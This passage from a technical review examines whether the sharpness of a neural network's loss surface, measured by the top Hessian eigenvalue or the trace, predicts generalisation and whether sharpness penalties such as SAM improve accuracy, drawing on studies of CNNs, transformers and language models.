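- **A penalty improves accuracy because it lowers sharpness.** This takes interventions that change sharpness in several unrelated ways, to see whether accuracy follows each time.

There is good evidence that penalties can lower sharpness. In Deng and Pang's 900 networks, for example, a larger SAM radius went with a lower λ1 in all 50 comparisons. The evidence is much more mixed on whether sharpness predicts test accuracy and whether lowering sharpness improves it. The answers to these two questions can differ, since a penalty might help every network it is applied to even if sharpness is useless for ranking networks trained in different ways.

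### Batch size and the early comparisons

In their 2016 study of batch sizes, Keskar and colleagues found the Hessian too expensive to compute, so they measured how far the loss could rise within a small region around the trained weights θ. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives their formula, which amounts to

sharpness = 100 × (highest nearby loss − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)).

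Networks trained with large batches were sharper by this measure and less accurate on new data. But batch size also changes gradient noise and the number of steps per epoch, and either could affect accuracy directly.

Wen, Luk and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, added noise to the gradients in large-batch training. On CIFAR-100, a VGG16 network reached 72.83% validation accuracy with batches of 128, 69.45% with batches of 4,096, and 72.11% with large batches plus noise. In every model they examined, λ1 was lower with the noise than without it.

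That result depended on corrections to λ1, whose uncorrected values were inconsistent even between runs with identical settings. Wen, Luk and colleagues therefore folded the batch normalisation parameters into the weights, and rescaled the outputs of layers without normalisation to reduce overconfidence. They fitted the rescaling on the test data, so the corrected λ1 contains some information about test performance.

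Yiding Jiang and colleagues ran the largest of the early comparisons in 2019. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers with many different settings, and tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation. Measures of sharpness predicted it best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe two reasons for caution. First, Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that Jiang's protocol could hide the settings in which a measure failed. Second, studies of this kind usually vary the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, which all change the effective amount of noise in SGD, so a correlation that holds across all four may be a single result rather than four independent ones.

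### Regularised networks with a larger λ1

In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalised the largest singular value (the spectral norm) of each weight matrix rather than λ1. They also measured λ1 for a DenseNet trained in four ways on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy and the generalisation gap, both in percentage points.

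| Training method | Accuracy, batch 64 | Accuracy, batch 4,096 | Gap, batch 64 | Gap, batch 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 67.5 | 63.9 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| Weight decay | 71.8 | 67.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Adversarial training | 67.5 | 64.9 | 29.9 | 11.0 |
| Singular-value penalty | 70.9 | 69.7 | 9.5 | 5.1 |

Without regularisation, the larger batch gave a larger λ1 and a lower accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But the regularised networks tended to have both a larger λ1 and a higher accuracy than the unregularised ones, and the singular-value penalty gave the largest λ1. Yoshida and Miyato's conclusion that the networks with the largest λ1 generalised best holds for batches of 4,096, but with batches of 64, weight decay gave a higher accuracy and a smaller generalisation gap than the singular-value penalty.

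They attribute the reversal to the size of the weights, because a step of fixed length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. DenseNet normally uses batch normalisation, so shrinking the weights can raise λ1 with almost no effect on the network's predictions.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, found the same reversal in logistic regression, where that explanation fails because the model has no hidden layers to rescale without changing the predictions. On handwritten digits, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.0001 and then 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%. Over the same three settings, λ1 rose from 12.26 to 14.17 and 15.84, and the trace rose by about 29% overall.

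The differences were far larger in deep networks. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, λ1 was almost 30 times as large with weight decay as without it, and validation accuracy was more than five percentage points higher. Both versions fitted over 99.99% of the training examples. Gadam is a version of Adam that averages the weights over training. A VGG-16 network trained with Gadam generalised better than one trained with SGD, although the Gadam network's λ1 was almost 40 times as large.

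### How growing weights flatten the loss

Granziol's explanation is that large weights make a classifier confident, and confidence flattens cross-entropy. Logistic regression with a single weight w is enough to show this. For an input x, the model gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose that every training example is either x = 1 with label +1 or x = −1 with label −1. The correct label then always has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and

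training loss = log(1 + e^(−w)), second derivative = p(1 − p).

Both approach zero as w grows. There is no minimum, so gradient descent keeps increasing w.

Now suppose that 10% of new examples have the opposite label, and that by chance the training set contained no such examples. The expected loss on new data is log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1w, because the loss on each example with the opposite label is higher by w.

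| w | Training loss | Curvature | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1.000 |

From w = 2.2 to w = 10, the curvature falls by a factor of about 2,000 while the loss on new data triples. Adding a weight-decay term of 0.023w² stops training near w = 2.2, where the curvature is much higher and the loss on new data is much lower. Accuracy on new data is 90% for any positive w, so the example shows a difference only in the loss. In Granziol's networks, accuracy was worse as well.

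Granziol argues that, in a deep network at low loss, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks as the weights grow. The exponential eventually dominates, so the Hessian shrinks too. A defender of flatness can fairly reply that such comparisons involve networks at different training losses, so λ1 mostly reflects how close each network's loss is to zero. But in that case λ1 alone is a poor guide to test accuracy, and penalising it can reward overconfidence.

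### Correlations in transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their study to remove the effects of weight scale and confidence. Their main measure, which follows adaptive SAM, is the largest rise in loss when each weight may change by at most a small fraction of its size, such as 0.2%. They average this rise over sets of 256 training examples. A second version also divides the network's outputs by their standard deviation across classes, so that a network can't appear flatter just by scaling up its last layer.

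The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and test error where they state one. The flat-minimum hypothesis predicts a positive correlation.

| Networks | What varied | Relation to test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, augmentation, final learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, augmentation | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered images |
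| 50 BERT models, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, mixup, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Same as for ResNet-18 | −0.68 without output rescaling |

CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions. The altered images included drawings and other renditions of the ImageNet classes, and the flatter models consistently did worse on them.

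The ImageNet networks had not fitted their training data perfectly, so the gradient, rather than the curvature, could have dominated the sharpness measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness, and none supported even the weaker hypothesis that the flattest networks generalise well, however well the sharp ones generalise.

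The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Higher rates generally gave lower sharpness on CIFAR-10 and in the CLIP models. When a network trains from random weights, a high rate often improves accuracy. In fine-tuning, a high rate distorts the features learned in pretraining, which hurts accuracy on unusual images. Sharpness would then correlate positively with error in training from random weights and negatively in fine-tuning, even if it had no effect on error.

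This confounding weakens the early positive results as much as the later negative ones. Among ResNet-18 networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but those networks differed in learning rate and SAM radius. The BERT comparison avoids this confounding because only the seed varied. Error on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not predict it. However, changing only the seed may produce little variation in sharpness, which would make any link hard to detect.

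Later studies have not strengthened the case for λ1 as a predictor of generalisation. Shoham and colleagues found that it barely correlated with the generalisation gap, and Deng and Pang's pooled results went against the hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any one measure could predict test accuracy on all data. They extend the two-weight model to many coordinates, each with a pair of weights ui and vi and a coefficient βi = uivi. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each pair is balanced, the trace at a minimum is 2Σ|βi| and λ1 is 2 max|βi|. Coefficients of (1, 0) give a trace of 2 and a λ1 of 2, while (0.6, 0.6) gives 2.4 and 1.2. The trace tends to be lower for solutions that use few inputs and λ1 for solutions that spread over many, so which of them predicts accuracy depends on whether the true relation involves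 few inputs or many.

### Changing λ1 on purpose

Correlations cannot show whether a penalty works by lowering sharpness. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, tests this more directly by changing λ1 in several ways and checking whether test accuracy changes too. Most experiments used VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and every run stopped at 99% training accuracy, which limits differences in training loss.

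| Intervention | Effect on λ1 | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | Falls | Unchanged |
| Larger SAM radius, batch of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batch of 5,000 | Falls | Unchanged or slightly lower |
| Very strong dropout | Falls | Falls |
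| Adding batch normalisation, high learning rate | Similar | Rises |

The dropout experiments used a small network trained on pictures of clothing. Dropping up to 20% of the units improved accuracy, but dropping 70% gave worse accuracy than dropping 10%, even though λ1 was lower.

The SAM rows are the most relevant to eigenvalue penalties. SAM lowered λ1 at both batch sizes but improved accuracy at only one. The same happened with a residual network without normalisation. With batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at the large batch size too, although that test used a single random seed. Lowering λ1 is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, at least in networks without normalisation.

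The trace might still be more closely linked to test accuracy than λ1 is. In theory, SAM lowers λ1 when it uses full batches and the trace when each batch is a single example, so SAM's gain in test accuracy with small batches could come from a lower trace. Kaur and colleagues measured only λ1 and note that their findings may not extend to the trace.

### When the flattest solution is wrong

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied the trace in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their experiments, each input was a list of 30 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. The training set contained 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. They trained with SAM on one example at a time, the version that lowers the trace.

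For squared error without the factor of ½, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. A unit that is active on an example, with activation h and output weight v, adds v²|x|² + h² to the squared length for that example, where |x| is the length of the input with a 1 appended for the bias. This contribution is at least 2|x||vh|. At a perfect fit, the products vh sum to the label, which is ±1, so the squared length is at least 2|x|. With d = 30, |x| is √31, so the trace is at least 4√31, about 22.3.

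A network reaches this minimum whenever all its active units push the output in the same direction and |v||x| = h for each of them, however many examples share a unit. One network with the minimum trace has a separate unit for every training example, with a bias that switches the unit off for all the others. This network has memorised the training set and outputs zero for almost every new input. Another network with the same trace has only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is right on every input.

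A small change to the network alters the result:

| Network | Are all the flattest solutions accurate? | Result of training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, with enough examples | Accurate |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with a suitable training set | Accurate |
| Biases | No | Inaccurate |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Accurate |

Without a bias, a unit that is inactive on an input x is active on −x (unless its weighted input is zero), so it can't respond to only one example. The flattest solutions then have small weights, which limits their error on new data.

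With biases, SAM reached a flatter but much less accurate solution than gradient descent with weight decay, and its accuracy began to fall after 4,000 epochs. Lowering the trace hurt accuracy here, and an explicit trace penalty would not favour the more accurate solution either.

The network with layer normalisation is the most puzzling. It also has a memorising solution with the lowest possible trace, yet training with SAM reached a solution with almost perfect test accuracy, so something other than flatness must have determined the outcome. Wen, Li and Ma prove that both kinds of solution exist, but they show only by experiment which one SAM reaches, and they do not explain why. These cases refute a general rule, but the networks and the task are too small to show how often it fails in practice.

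### Language models

The best evidence in favour of flatness in language models comes from a comparison that holds the training loss fixed. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words and then tested them on other tasks. They generated the text from random grammars and similar sources so that they knew the lowest achievable loss and could compare models that had nearly reached it. Because the supply of text was unlimited, the models' loss was almost the same on training text and new text. The models still differed in how useful they were for the other tasks.

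Two transformers, each with 235 million weights, had the same pretraining loss of 3.20. The one trained normally had a Hessian trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a later task. The other, trained with an extra objective meant to damage later performance, had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and accuracy on another task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. When training continued after the loss had levelled off, the trace kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

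Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the continued fall to the noise in SGD. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word with certainty, so the gradients on individual examples don't vanish at the minimum. The covariance of these gradients there equals the Hessian, and the researchers prove that this noise moves the weights along the surface of minima towards points where the Hessian's trace is lower. For a simple language of matching brackets, they also prove that the flattest one-layer transformer learns a feature that transfers to a related task.

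This addresses the objection about loss level but does not establish causation. The experiments varied the objective, model size and training length, and each could change the learned features and the trace separately.

Fewer studies intervene on sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applied SAM to an OLMo-2 model with one billion weights during a short mid-training phase, between the main pretraining and fine-tuning. The model then forgot less when fine-tuned on two sets of mathematical problems and one of general instructions, but not when fine-tuned on texts about music. It also degraded less when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Fine-tuning and rounding both change the weights, so a flatter loss should help with both almost by definition. This benefit is different from higher accuracy on new data of the same kind.

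The results of Singh and colleagues are still the most relevant to that second benefit. They found that plain SAM did harm and a modified version helped slightly.

Sharpness measurements are also harder to trust for large models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates their sharpness from how much the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. The estimate followed the true λ1 closely throughout the pretraining of Pythia-14m, but that model has only 14 million weights, and the estimate is intended for models with billions.

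Kalra and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was still an open question how sharpness relates to later performance in large language models. The interventions described here do not settle it, because they were tested on models of at most about a billion weights and used SAM or a variant of it rather than penalising eigenvalues directly. The missing experiment is to train large language models with several strengths of a λ1 or trace penalty, tune the learning rate for each, and compare the models at equal pretraining loss. Granziol and Juarev computed spectra for models of up to 100 billion weights, so measuring the resulting spectra seems feasible, and the main obstacle is probably the cost of the training runs.
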